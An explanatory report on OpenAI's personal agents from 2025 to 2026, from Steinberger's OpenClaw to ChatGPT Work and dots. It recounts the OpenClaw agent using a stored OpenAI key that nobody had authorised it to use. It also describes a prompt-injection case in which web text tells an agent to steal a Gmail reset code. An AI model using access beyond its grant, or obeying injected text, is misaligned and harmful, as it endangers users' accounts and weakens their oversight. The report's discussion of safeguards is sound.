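# OpenAI's personal agents after Peter Steinberger joined in 2026

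## The hire and what OpenAI promised in February 2026

Peter Steinberger is an Austrian programmer who wrote OpenClaw, a free, open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In February 2026 he joined OpenAI to work on personal agents, which are AI systems that act for one person across that person's apps, files and accounts. For example, a personal agent asked about dinner on Friday checks when you are free, books a table and adds it to your calendar, where a chatbot would suggest restaurants.

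OpenAI later launched two products of this kind in 2026: ChatGPT Work, an agent for delegated tasks, in July, and a line of always-on agents called dots in September. These products did not necessarily result from the hire, because OpenAI had been offering agents for a year before Steinberger arrived and disclosed little about what he would build when it hired him.

### Steinberger and OpenClaw

Steinberger grew up in rural Austria, studied software engineering in Vienna and spent 13 years on PSPDFKit, a company whose software lets other companies' apps display and edit PDF files. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, writes that he exited the company in 2023 for a reported €100 million and had a long burnout around that time. He returned to programming in April 2025. While building a small tool to analyze Twitter, he found that AI could now handle the repetitive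 parts of writing code, and he began a series of experiments.

Steinberger started OpenClaw that November as a way to text his own computer. In notes for a conference talk, written before OpenAI hired him, he says a program on his machine picked up his WhatsApp message, passed the text to Claude, the AI made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and sent the answer back to his phone. The first version took about an hour to build. Then, on a trip to Morocco, he absentmindedly sent it a voice message, although he had written no code for audio. The agent identified the file's format, converted the file, found an OpenAI access key stored on his computer, used it to transcribe the recording with OpenAI's service, and replied. Steinberger describes this as the moment the idea clicked for him. Nobody had told the agent it could use that key, but its broad access to his computer allowed it to.

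Steinberger kept giving the agent access to more of his accounts and devices, including Gmail, his calendar and contacts, WhatsApp, the lights and cameras at home, and the temperature control for his bed. It checked him in for a flight on the British Airways website after finding his passport in his Dropbox folder. He also gave it a timer and a "heartbeat", a signal that wakes the agent at intervals, so that it could act without a message from him. It kept telling him to go to sleep when he worked late and reminded him of his promises to go to the gym. Its memory of past conversations was stored in ordinary files on his laptop.

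Other people wanted the same thing. Fans described an assistant that could keep up with email, deal with insurers and check in for flights, according to Reuters' *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI has hired the developer behind AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) adds coding and online shopping. By February 15, less than three months after the first code appeared, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, counted 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project had by then changed its name twice, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw, after a dispute with Anthropic over the first name. Meanwhile, security researchers were warning about how much of a person's life the agent could access.

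OpenClaw has no AI model of its own. A *model* is the trained system that takes in text or images and produces a response. The *product* a user gets combines a model with an app, memory, connections and safety checks. The same model can be used in several products, and a product with a strong model can still have weak safety checks. OpenClaw could run on Claude or on OpenAI's models, so the experience Steinberger brought to OpenAI was in building products around models.

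### The announcements of February 14 and 15

Steinberger had offers, and he spent the week before the announcement in San Francisco talking to the major AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta approached him personally. *OpenAI in Advanced Talks to Hire OpenClaw Founder* (The Information, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also discussing jobs for a handful of people who helped maintain OpenClaw, and that the group would likely work on personal agents "as well as other products". According to Roytburg, Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers for OpenClaw.

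Steinberger announced his decision on his website on Saturday, February 14. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but that this didn't excite him because he had already spent 13 years on a company. He thought joining OpenAI was the fastest way to bring agents to everyone. His own agent had free access to his computer, and his next goal was to "build an agent that even my mum can use". He wrote that this would take a much broader change, access to the newest models and research, and "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

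Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed with a post on X on Sunday, February 15, saying that Steinberger was joining "to drive the next generation of personal agents". Mijares Torres (2026) reported this the same day in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. Padmanabhan (2026), in *OpenAI ropes in OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger to lead personal agent push*, quotes the rest of the post. Altman praised Steinberger's ideas about "very smart agents interacting with each other" and wrote, "We expect this will quickly become core to our product offerings." He also called the future "extremely multi-agent" and gave this as a reason to support open-source software.

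Both men promised that OpenClaw would stay open source and move to a foundation, with continued support from OpenAI, which was already a sponsor. Steinberger wanted the foundation to remain a home for people who want to own their data, and to support more models and companies. Roytburg reports that some critics still saw the move as a sellout. Part of OpenClaw's appeal was that it kept a user's assistant and its memories on the user's own hardware, and Steinberger was joining a company that keeps them in its own data centers. The OpenClaw Foundation now exists. It lists OpenAI among its partners and describes a team inside OpenAI, Claw Labs, that Steinberger leads.

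The announcements left out most of what an outsider would need to trace Steinberger's influence later. OpenAI did not disclose his exact role or start date, as Padmanabhan noted, or say whether the work would lead to a new product or to additions to ChatGPT. On timing, Altman said only "quickly". Steinberger did not mention in his post any OpenClaw maintainers coming with him.

### What OpenAI already had

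OpenAI had released its first agent for the general public, Operator, on January 23, 2025, more than a year before the hire. At the launch, Altman defined agents as AI systems that "can do work for you independently". Willison (2025) quotes this definition in *Introducing Operator* and calls the term "agent" notoriously vague. Operator used its own web browser, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Its model, Computer-Using Agent, worked from screenshots of a page and clicked, scrolled and typed as a person would. Operator could fill in forms or order groceries. At first, only US subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it.

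OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists several points at which the user had to step in. The user had to take over the browser to type passwords and card numbers, and had to watch while Operator used email and banking sites. Before sending an email or submitting an order, Operator was supposed to stop for an *approval*, the user's consent to a particular action. Approvals catch mistakes, but each one also takes up some of the time that the agent was meant to save. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) made this complaint at launch, noting that the demonstrations covered tasks that were already easy without an agent. OpenAI also conceded that Operator struggled with managing calendars, a common task for a personal assistant.

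ChatGPT agent replaced Operator on July 17, 2025. Operator had only a browser, but ChatGPT agent had a whole virtual computer, so it could download a file, run code on it and turn the result into a spreadsheet or slide deck. Users could set a finished task to repeat, such as a report every Monday morning. The agent could also use what OpenAI then called connectors and this report calls *plugins*, which let ChatGPT read from, or act in, an outside app. With a Gmail plugin, for example, ChatGPT can summarize the morning's mail without the user pasting anything in. The 2025 versions were mostly limited to reading. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the agent could find a free slot in a connected calendar, but the user had to log in through the agent's browser before it could change anything there.

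More access brought more exposure to *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone places text in a web page, email or file so that an agent reading it follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check the calendar and recent emails. On a website, the agent reads a comment in which an attacker has planted instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious site. If the agent complies, the attacker can take over an account without touching the user's computer. OpenAI trained the agent to resist such text, monitored it for signs of an attack and required approval before consequential actions, but acknowledged that the overall risk was higher than with Operator.

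The help page also advised against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything," which is much like what people loved OpenClaw for.

| | Operator (January 2025) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenClaw (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | A browser on OpenAI's servers | A virtual computer on OpenAI's servers | The user's own machine |
| What it can reach | Websites | Websites, plus data from connected apps | Whatever the user opens to it, including files, messages and home devices |
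| What starts a task | A request | A request or a fixed schedule | A chat message, a schedule or the agent's own heartbeat |

So OpenAI already had several features that look like OpenClaw's legacy before Steinberger joined: a separate computer for the agent, connections to mail and calendars, recurring tasks, and approvals. It lacked an assistant that stays on, remembers its user from day to day, and starts work unprompted. The usage limits alone ruled that out. Subscribers to Plus, the cheaper individual plan, got 40 agent requests a month, and scheduled runs counted toward the limit, so a single daily task would have used about three quarters of the allowance. ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and OpenAI now directs its users to ChatGPT Work, which it introduced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

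### Questions for the later products

The February promises are vague, but they can still be checked against later products. Altman's prediction that personal agents would become "core" would come true if OpenAI offered an agent to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers and featured it prominently in the product, but not if it only released a research preview for the most expensive plan, as it did at first with Operator. Availability by plan and country therefore matters as much as anything in a launch post.

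Steinberger's goal of building an agent for his mother is demanding. OpenClaw suited people who were comfortable installing software and deciding what it could access. Someone without that knowledge needs an agent that is safe by default, because they cannot be expected to recognize a prompt injection or to judge a long series of approval requests well. OpenAI can describe its safeguards, but outsiders need to test how well they work, including whether the agent asks for approval at the right moments and what stops it when the user has approved something unwise.

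"Extremely multi-agent" could mean two things. One person's agent might split a big job, such as planning a move, among several other agents and collect the results. Or agents belonging to different people might deal with each other, as when yours and a friend's agree on a date for dinner. Altman's phrase about agents "interacting with each other" fits both readings. The second is much harder to make safe, because every message from someone else's agent is untrusted text.

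A product that fits Steinberger's vision is weak evidence that he built it, because OpenAI and its competitors were already moving in that direction. Better evidence would be a statement from him or OpenAI that ties him to a particular product, or a feature that OpenClaw had and OpenAI's 2025 agents did not.

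## Agents that carry out a delegated task: ChatGPT Work

A delegated-task agent takes a goal from its user, works on it for minutes or hours, returns a result and stops. If you ask it for help with a budget, it finds last year's figures in your files, builds the spreadsheet and returns it for you to check, whereas a chatbot only suggests what to include. An always-on agent, such as the dots that OpenAI launched in September 2026, keeps working toward a goal between conversations.

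Stopping lets the user check the work before the agent does anything else, although the user can't take back an email it has already sent. It also means that the user has to notice when something needs doing, whereas Steinberger's agent told him to go to bed without being asked.

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on July 9, 2026, is its main agent of this kind.

### Releases from February to September 2026

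OpenAI developed many parts of ChatGPT Work in Codex, its coding agent. On February 2, twelve days before Steinberger announced his move, OpenAI released a desktop app that let programmers run several Codex agents at once. Over the spring it gave Codex plugins, a "goal mode" in which the agent keeps working until it meets the user's criteria, and the ability to operate Windows programs by clicking and typing. In April it also introduced workspace agents, which run on Codex. A team can build a workspace agent once and share it in ChatGPT or Slack.

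Meanwhile, OpenAI was working toward a single "super app". Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* reports that this effort became public at the start of March and describes it as a merger of ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas. OpenAI dropped some older products during this effort. It moved the daily updates of Pulse, a feature for Pro subscribers, into scheduled tasks in June, and it set August 9 as the last day for Atlas.

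The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI listed no regional limit where the last column names no region. The EEA (European Economic Area) is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

| Date | Release | Plans at release | Devices and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Codex app | Plans with Codex; Free and Go for a limited time | macOS; Windows from March 4 |
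| March 26 | Plugins in Codex | Codex users | Codex |
| April 22 | Workspace agents | Organizations | ChatGPT and Slack |
| May 14 | Control of Codex from a phone (preview) | All plans | iOS and Android, with Codex running on a Mac; supported regions |
| May 21 | Goal mode, general release | Codex users | Codex app and programmers' tools |
| May 29 | Codex operates Windows programs | Eligible Codex users | Windows; not in the EEA, UK or Switzerland |
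| June 8 | Sending Gmail or Outlook email from a chat | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise | Web |
| June 17 | Rebuilt scheduled tasks | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise | ChatGPT |
| July 9 | ChatGPT Work | Desktop: all plans. Web and mobile: Pro, Enterprise and Edu, then Plus and Business | All supported regions |
| August 13 | Computer History | Pro, Business, Enterprise | macOS; not in the EEA, UK or Switzerland until August 20, and then for Pro |
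| August 20 | Apple Messages plugin | All plans | Macs with Apple's own chips |
| August 25 | Tasks triggered by Gmail, Slack or GitHub | Plus, Pro | Web, iOS, Android |
| August 25 | Work on signed-in websites | Plus, Pro | Web and mobile |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna models in Work and Codex | Varies by plan | Work and Codex |
| September 29 | Dots | Pro, Business Premium; Enterprise as a beta | Supported markets; Pro access not in the EEA, UK or Switzerland |

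Less than five months after Altman predicted that personal agents would become core to OpenAI's products, the company added one to its main app, beside ordinary chat. *ChatGPT Work*, the current product page, lists the agent as available on every plan on desktop, and on Plus and higher plans on the web and phones. Operator's first release was available to far fewer users, so Altman's prediction has held up well on availability.

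### How ChatGPT Work handles a task

The user first chooses where the agent will work. On the web or a phone, it runs on OpenAI's servers, where it can use files the user adds to the chat but cannot open the user's hard drive. In the desktop app, the user can also run a task on their own computer, give the agent access to a local folder and let it use other programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, a help page, warns that the company may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally. A local task therefore differs from OpenClaw, which kept the agent's memory in files on the user's laptop.

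Next, the user describes the outcome they want. Suppose you are a choir's treasurer and want a budget for next season, with a one-page summary for the committee. You attach last year's spreadsheet, say that ticket prices can't go up, and ask for a separate line for each concert. OpenAI recommends including constraints like these and the criteria you will use to judge the result.

Work then breaks the job into smaller steps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education* says teachers can review the agent's plan and then follow its progress. In the choir example, if the plan reuses last year's hall rental price, you could tell the agent to look for the new quote in your email.

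To find that quote, the agent needs a plugin with access to your mailbox. You install the Gmail plugin and connect your account once. After that, ChatGPT selects the plugin when a request calls for it, or you can name it by typing "@" and "Gmail". Plugins can now make changes as well as read information. For example, the Google Calendar plugin creates events, according to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*. The same page describes *skills*, which are saved instructions for how a user wants a job done, such as the committee's preferred layout. If a service has no plugin, the agent can try its website in a browser. On desktop, it can also operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing.

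While ChatGPT Work is running, you can answer its questions or redirect it. It pauses for approval before some actions, such as sending the summary to the committee. At the end it delivers the files, which can be documents, spreadsheets, slides or a small website that OpenAI calls a Site. It should also list open questions and decisions that a person still has to make. You can ask for corrections in the same chat.

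OpenAI says that Work can keep working on a project for hours, which would be a large improvement on 2025. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) describes the site's earlier test of the agent in the Atlas browser, in which automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. The test gives a baseline for judging Work, though it covered an older product.

OpenAI's evidence consists mostly of success stories. It says its finance team cut the monthly closing of the books from days to hours, and that a salesperson got a tailored prototype to a customer within 24 hours instead of the usual weeks. A marketing head at Zapier, which sells software for connecting apps, credits Work with revealing seven figures in potential sales. OpenAI chose these examples and gave no count of failed attempts or errors in the finished files. It also reported that in its own attack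 tests, an automatic reviewer blocked every attempt to extract protected data. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* points out that nobody outside the company had verified this result.

OpenAI suggests starting with a task you already know well. This is good advice because a neat slide deck looks just as convincing when its figures are wrong, and someone who knows the subject is more likely to notice the errors.

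### What came from Codex

By July, more than 5 million people were using Codex every week, and more than 1 million were using it for work other than software development. Writing a marketing brief or turning a pile of invoices into a spreadsheet takes much the same operations as coding. The agent reads a folder of files, edits them, runs programs and checks the output. Similarly, OpenClaw could answer Steinberger's voice message because it could run commands on his computer.

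Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the Codex and ChatGPT app, said in an interview for Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp* that code is the foundation of both Work and Codex. He said that the switch between them in the app "does not affect what this product can do". The switch changes what the user sees, so Codex shows programmers the code and the changes to it, while Work puts the finished document first.

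Work and Codex also count usage in the same way, so a long task uses more of a subscriber's allowance than a short one. On desktop, Work builds on the controls that Codex gave companies over files, apps and network access. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation from March describes the default setup on a user's computer as a *sandbox*, in which the operating system usually confines the agent to the current project folder, with network access turned off. A separate policy determines when the agent must ask for approval. An assistant that handles email can't work under such tight limits, so an agent for office work needs more access than a coding agent does.

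OpenAI had the Codex app, the technical basis of Work, before it hired Steinberger, so he can't be credited with that basis. He could still have influenced what the company built on top of it.

### What the product's leads said about it

*OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users* (Nolan, 2026) describes Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core product and platform, as the person in charge of the super app. Sottiaux told the Financial Times that OpenAI wants to build "your own personal agent" to help in every part of a person's life, at work or outside it. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*, PYMNTS's report on the July launch, repeated the remark. The ambition closely matches Altman's announcement of Steinberger's hire, but the first release was mainly an office tool, and its launch examples were budgets, sales meetings and campaign briefs.

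In an interview republished as *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet*, Sottiaux said OpenAI prefers a series of small releases because it can collect feedback on each one. The field moves so fast, he said, that "you can't really afford to do a big splash and be wrong". The August releases fit that approach, since OpenAI shipped the more personal features one at a time and limited several of them to some plans or regions at first.

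Ambrosino called the July app "the start of the superapp" and said it could do anything a person can do on a computer. He complained that other companies' agents for office work "nerf" (deliberately weaken) abilities that coding agents have. For example, an agent might refuse to book something with the user's credit card. OpenAI wanted Work to refuse less often and ask permission instead. This makes the agent more useful, but more depends on how the user answers each request.

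Ambrosino was more cautious about personal data. ChatGPT has years of conversations with some users, and an agent could use them to choose a barber or a restaurant. He said OpenAI had decided, after some internal debate, that Work wouldn't rely heavily on the information it had about a user unless the user asked it to.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that many of the company's staff connect ChatGPT to Slack, which gives the agent access to their work conversations. He wrote that their colleagues "really don't like" it when someone else's ChatGPT contacts them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the person asked. Better safeguards won't fix this, because an agent can annoy the recipient even when it has permission to send a message and sends the right one.

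### Websites, messages and computer activity

In its early weeks, Work on the web and phones had a browser that could not log in to any site or make payments, according to Zapier. Since August 25, it has been able to work on some sites that require an account. When a task requires a login, ChatGPT shows the login screen, and the user doesn't have to turn on a general setting first. The user types in the password, which OpenAI says the model never sees, and the agent continues. The site may keep the user signed in for later tasks. In ChatGPT's settings, the user can delete the browser's data for one site or for all of them.

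OpenAI suggests using this to sign up for electricity in a new apartment, book an appointment at the motor vehicle office or look up the cost of an X-ray on an insurer's site. Work is supposed to ask for confirmation before it completes a reservation or payment. Operator also let users log in through its browser, so OpenAI was partly restoring a feature it had offered in January 2025. Work now comes close to matching OpenClaw's flight check-in, but someone running it in the cloud would first have to connect Dropbox or upload the passport.

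With the Apple Messages plugin, ChatGPT can search and summarize a user's text conversations on a Mac, and draft and send replies. According to Fortune (2026), the user must first install the plugin and grant ChatGPT three macOS permissions. AppleScript lets it send commands to other programs, Accessibility lets it operate their controls, and Full Disk Access lets it read protected files, including many unrelated to messages. OpenAI told Fortune that ChatGPT does not index the conversations and reads them only when a request calls for it.

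Apple encrypts iMessages so that outsiders can't read them as they travel between devices. The plugin reads the messages from the Mac's disk, where the user can read them too, so it doesn't break that encryption. An expert interviewed by Fortune said that for people who deliberately use encrypted messaging for sensitive conversations, "it becomes dangerous". The other people in those conversations have no say in whether ChatGPT reads their messages.

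By default, the user approves the text and the recipients before ChatGPT sends anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reports that users can give lasting approval instead, though OpenAI advises care. It also reports that some tasks can disable the approval prompt, a defect OpenAI acknowledges. Messages could then go out without the user's consent even if they kept the default setting. Until OpenAI fixes this, it is safest to use the plugin for reading and to send important messages yourself.

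Computer History, released a week before the Messages plugin, gives ChatGPT a record of what the user has been doing on their Mac. If you spent the morning comparing three venues in browser tabs, you could ask the agent to continue without explaining which ones you meant. 9to5Mac reports that the feature records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. It replaced an experiment called Chronicle, which relied on screenshots. OpenAI says the new version captures no screenshots or sound and leaves out private browsing.

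Computer History is off by default. A user has to turn on both Computer History and ChatGPT's memory, and in a company an administrator must first grant access. The user can choose which apps and sites to include, pause recording, and inspect or delete entries. The feature goes well beyond the limited use of memory that Ambrosino described a month earlier, but it still follows his rule that the user should ask for it. It covers activity that OpenClaw's memory of past conversations would not have included.

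### Tasks that start without a new request

With scheduled tasks, a user writes an instruction once and ChatGPT carries it out later, or repeatedly. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends running the task by hand first, correcting the result, then telling ChatGPT when to repeat it. A briefing before each day's meetings, for example, requires the user to connect Gmail and Google Calendar and set a time. A monitoring task checks for a change, such as a package delivery, and notifies the user when there is something to report. It can use information from earlier runs and stop once it meets a condition the user has set.

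OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists current limits of 3 active tasks for Free and Go users, 5 for Plus users, and 15 for Pro users. Paid subscribers can run a recurring task up to once an hour, and Free users up to once a day. A Plus user with five hourly tasks would have 120 runs a day, compared with 40 requests a month with the old ChatGPT agent, although long tasks can use up the allowance sooner.

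When a user connects a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature, ChatGPT may create a weekly update task that the user did not ask for. The user then has to pause or delete the task to stop the updates.

A schedule still differs from OpenClaw's heartbeat, because it wakes ChatGPT only to do a job that the user has already described.

Event-triggered tasks bring ChatGPT closer to an assistant that reacts as things happen. When a new email arrives, Gmail notifies ChatGPT, which can summarize it or draft a reply. Slack messages and activity on GitHub can also start a task. The user has to:

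- connect the Gmail, Slack or GitHub account in ChatGPT's settings
- describe the event and the response to it in Work, then check the trigger, condition and instructions that ChatGPT proposes
- for Slack, add @ChatGPT to every channel that it should watch.

On Enterprise and Edu plans, an administrator must first allow these tasks. A user's event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour in total. If an action needs approval, the task waits until the user reviews it, so an urgent reply can go unsent while the user is asleep. On September 29, OpenAI also began letting other supported plugins start tasks from events in their apps.

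If a task is triggered by email, anyone who knows your address could start it by sending you a message, and could put a prompt injection in that message. Gmail tasks can filter by sender or subject, and it makes sense to filter by sender whenever the task concerns only a few people.

Zapier calls event-triggered tasks "a little glitchy" in its guide to the feature and recommends trying a few and watching them closely. Zapier sells a competing automation service and gives no failure rate, but its advice takes little effort to follow.

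## Always-on agents: dots

An always-on agent can find work that nobody described to it, unlike a scheduled or event-triggered task. It keeps working between conversations, uses the same memory across them, and can start a job or contact its user without a new request.

OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026, at DevDay, its annual developer conference. Each dot has its own cloud computer, so it can work while the user's laptop is closed.

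### How a dot differs from a scheduled task

A scheduled task has only some of these abilities. Suppose the choir's treasurer has ChatGPT list unanswered choir emails every Monday. The task runs while the treasurer is busy, and it can use what it found in earlier weeks. On Tuesday, the hall's manager writes that the spring concert has to move to another date. The task does nothing until the next Monday, when it lists this email. An event-triggered task would react on Tuesday, but it would do only what the treasurer had told it to do, such as summarize the email.

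An always-on agent that remembers the choir's plans should notice without being asked that the posters have the old date. It should then tell the treasurer and offer to write to the printer.

Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes a similar case from OpenAI's launch post. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. Dots find such jobs through what OpenAI calls proactive research. When the user isn't working with the dot, it reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help. Its tools for this are read-only, so it can look through a mailbox but can't send or change anything. Proactive research serves much the same purpose as OpenClaw's heartbeat.

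In practice, the two kinds of agent overlap. OpenAI's December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, suggests that a dot could watch several websites for apartments within the user's budget. A scheduled task could do that too. In another example, the dot finds that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request after the user approves. A scheduled task could handle each of those steps, but few people would think to set one up, whereas a dot can find the job without being told to look for it.

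In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) says he read OpenAI's email about dots several times and struggled to find anything new in it. His AI tools could already access his documents, correspondence and calendar, and automate recurring tasks. After trying a dot for a few days in his company's workspace, he described the change as a move from conversations to responsibilities.

### Setting up a dot and following its work

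At launch, users created their dot in the ChatGPT desktop app or on the desktop website. Users name the dot and choose its appearance, with options including a plain colored ring, a hexagon in a beret and a heart in sunglasses. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, chose a blue cloud with googly eyes and a bow tie and named it Kicker (Newton, 2026, *OpenAI connects the Dots*).

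The user then gives the dot a goal or an ongoing responsibility. Examples in 凤凰网's *ChatGPT一夜抄完半个AI圈，现场演示频频翻车* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, include planning next year's budget and handling bugs by following reports, testing fixes and drafting code changes. The user also connects the apps the job requires, using the same plugins as in ChatGPT. OpenAI says more than 4,000 apps are available. With Custom Rules, the user can set what the dot may do alone and what it must ask about.

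A new dot can use only its own Linux computer, according to *Posts tagged with "OpenAI"* on MacStories, a site about Apple products. When a task requires another tool, the dot asks for access. The site's reviewer found that these requests came at a natural pace and didn't feel like interruptions. This is easier for a beginner than deciding on a long list of permissions on the first day, because each request comes with a reason. However, the dot can also gain broad access through a series of requests that each seem sensible.

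A dot cannot open files or programs on the user's computer unless the user grants access. On a Mac, granting access takes a few clicks, but the connection works only while the ChatGPT app is open on that Mac. A dot can therefore search the user's email at night while their laptop is switched off, but it can't fetch a document from that laptop.

On the same day, OpenAI launched Space, a place for shared files where users can give their dot instructions by mentioning it in a document. In *Vibe Check*, a review for the publication Every, Shipper (2026) reports that a dot's edits appear very slowly when it works in Google Docs through its browser, but that documents in Space don't have this delay.

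The user talks to a dot in one long chat. Newton preferred this to Town, a competing agent that opens a new chat for every request, because he could always see where he had left off. Users can also call their dot or write to it in Slack or Microsoft Teams. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot carries context between these places, so a conversation that begins in Slack can continue in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post, adds that a dot learns its user's preferences and standards as they work together.

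A dot is supposed to contact its user when something important changes, or when it needs a decision or permission. In a demonstration at the launch, a dot worked for a team about to release Blossom, a fictional music app. The dot had already updated the calendar after noticing that a review meeting had moved, summarized the previous night's feedback from testers, and found a home page design the design team had submitted at the last minute. This shows what OpenAI wants dots to do, but a prepared demonstration is poor evidence of how often they succeed. 凤凰网 reported in its headline that live demonstrations at the event repeatedly went wrong.

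Since December, ChatGPT has also had an overview of what the dot is watching and working on. Users can check results and delete tasks there, according to oaoage's *dots* (2026), a report in Japanese. They can also pause the dot, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). An overview matters more for a dot than for ChatGPT Work, because users can't follow up on a job they don't know about.

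### Specialist dots for organizations

A personal dot works for one person, and OpenAI calls it "an extension of you". Reynar, whose company offers its own AI assistant, says this falls short in a business. If a vendor emails one employee a new contract renewal date, the colleagues who act on that date also need to know it.

OpenAI also offers specialist dots for organizations. Its launch post covers their use in Microsoft Agent 365, Microsoft's service for tracking a company's AI agents and controlling what they can access. A company that already manages other agents there could oversee a specialist dot alongside them. With any shared agent, including OpenAI's earlier workspace agents, the company has to decide who gives approvals, because there is no single user to ask.

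### Plans, prices and countries from September to December

OpenAI launched dots with a gradual rollout to Pro and Business Premium users aged 18 and over in supported markets, excluding Pro users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. Enterprise customers got a beta version that was off by default. Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them.

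On December 2, OpenAI began giving dots to Plus subscribers at no extra cost and made them available in the countries it had left out. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, said more efficient models had made the wider release possible.

| Plan | September 29 | December 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | No |
| Plus ($20 a month) | No | Yes, in supported regions worldwide |
| Pro ($100, $200 or $500 a month) | Yes, except in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Yes, including the EEA, Switzerland and the UK |
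| Business Standard | No | Yes |
| Business Premium | Yes, in supported markets | Yes |
| Enterprise | Beta, off by default | On by default |

The price of the cheapest individual plan with a dot thus fell from $100 to $20 a month in nine weeks. The Plus price is from *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan* (Levytam, 2026). The December release is the best evidence so far for Altman's prediction that personal agents would become core to OpenAI's products. Free ChatGPT users still don't have a dot. At the launch, Altman said to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday".

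It is harder to say how much a subscriber can do with a dot. For the first month, OpenAI did not count the use of dots toward the allowances of eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users. But a dot can pass large jobs to Codex or ChatGPT Work, and those did count, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the newsletter Ben's Bites. Someone who had their dot build software could therefore have used much more of their allowance than someone who mostly asked it questions.

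McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that OpenAI extended the higher limits for dots at the end of October. OpenAI also raised the allowance for Work and Codex on Pro and Business Premium plans, after subscribers objected to a planned cut for the $200 plan. This helped dot users too, because a dot's larger jobs draw on that allowance. In December, oaoage still described the generous limits for dots as temporary, with Work and Codex jobs counted at the normal rate. Plus subscribers therefore can't assume their dot will be able to do as much in a few months as it can now.

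OpenAI had planned to start charging Enterprise customers for dots on November 18 but moved the date to January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026). Dots are now on by default, so Enterprise administrators who don't want to pay for them should check the settings before that date.

OpenAI also added features over these months:

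- In October, a widget for iPhones and iPads gave users a quicker way to open the chat with their dot. New actions in Apple's Shortcuts app let them message, dictate to or call it, for example with the iPhone's Action button.
- On October 27, iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins became available on all ChatGPT plans. MacStories' reviewer had been using Google Calendar more because it was too hard to connect the dot to iCloud.
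- On October 28, Pro users in the US began to get a beta feature for texting their dot. Texting was still limited to Pro users in December.
- By December, users could also reach their dot through Apple CarPlay.
- On December 2, dots gained the ability to sign in to websites, with the user's approval, using passwords saved in ChatGPT or 1Password. Wallet, a feature for purchases that the user approves one at a time, became available to Plus users in the US as well as Pro users there.

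OpenAI's December examples of a dot's work are also more everyday than those from September, which included moving a company's code to a new system. The new ones include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and rearranging volunteers' shifts. These tasks are closer to the kind of agent Steinberger wanted to build for his mother.

There is little evidence of how many people use dots. Ortiz describes the launch as generally well received, and Shipper and MacStories' reviewer both say they got into the habit of using theirs. These are impressions, and the reviewers try new software for a living.

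### Dots and OpenClaw compared

Dots have the main features that drew people to OpenClaw, but OpenAI controls much more of the system.

| | OpenClaw | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's own machine | A cloud computer; it can also use a computer that the user connects |
| Who can inspect the code | Anyone | OpenAI |
| Which models it accepts | Models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra at launch |
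| How it remembers | Files on the user's machine | Memory in OpenAI's service, shared between the app and text messages |
| How users reach it | Chat apps such as WhatsApp | ChatGPT, phone calls, Slack and Teams; text messages for Pro users in the US |
| What starts unprompted work | The heartbeat | Proactive research in connected apps |
| What it costs | The software is free; the user provides the machine and access to a model | Included in plans from $20 a month, within usage limits |

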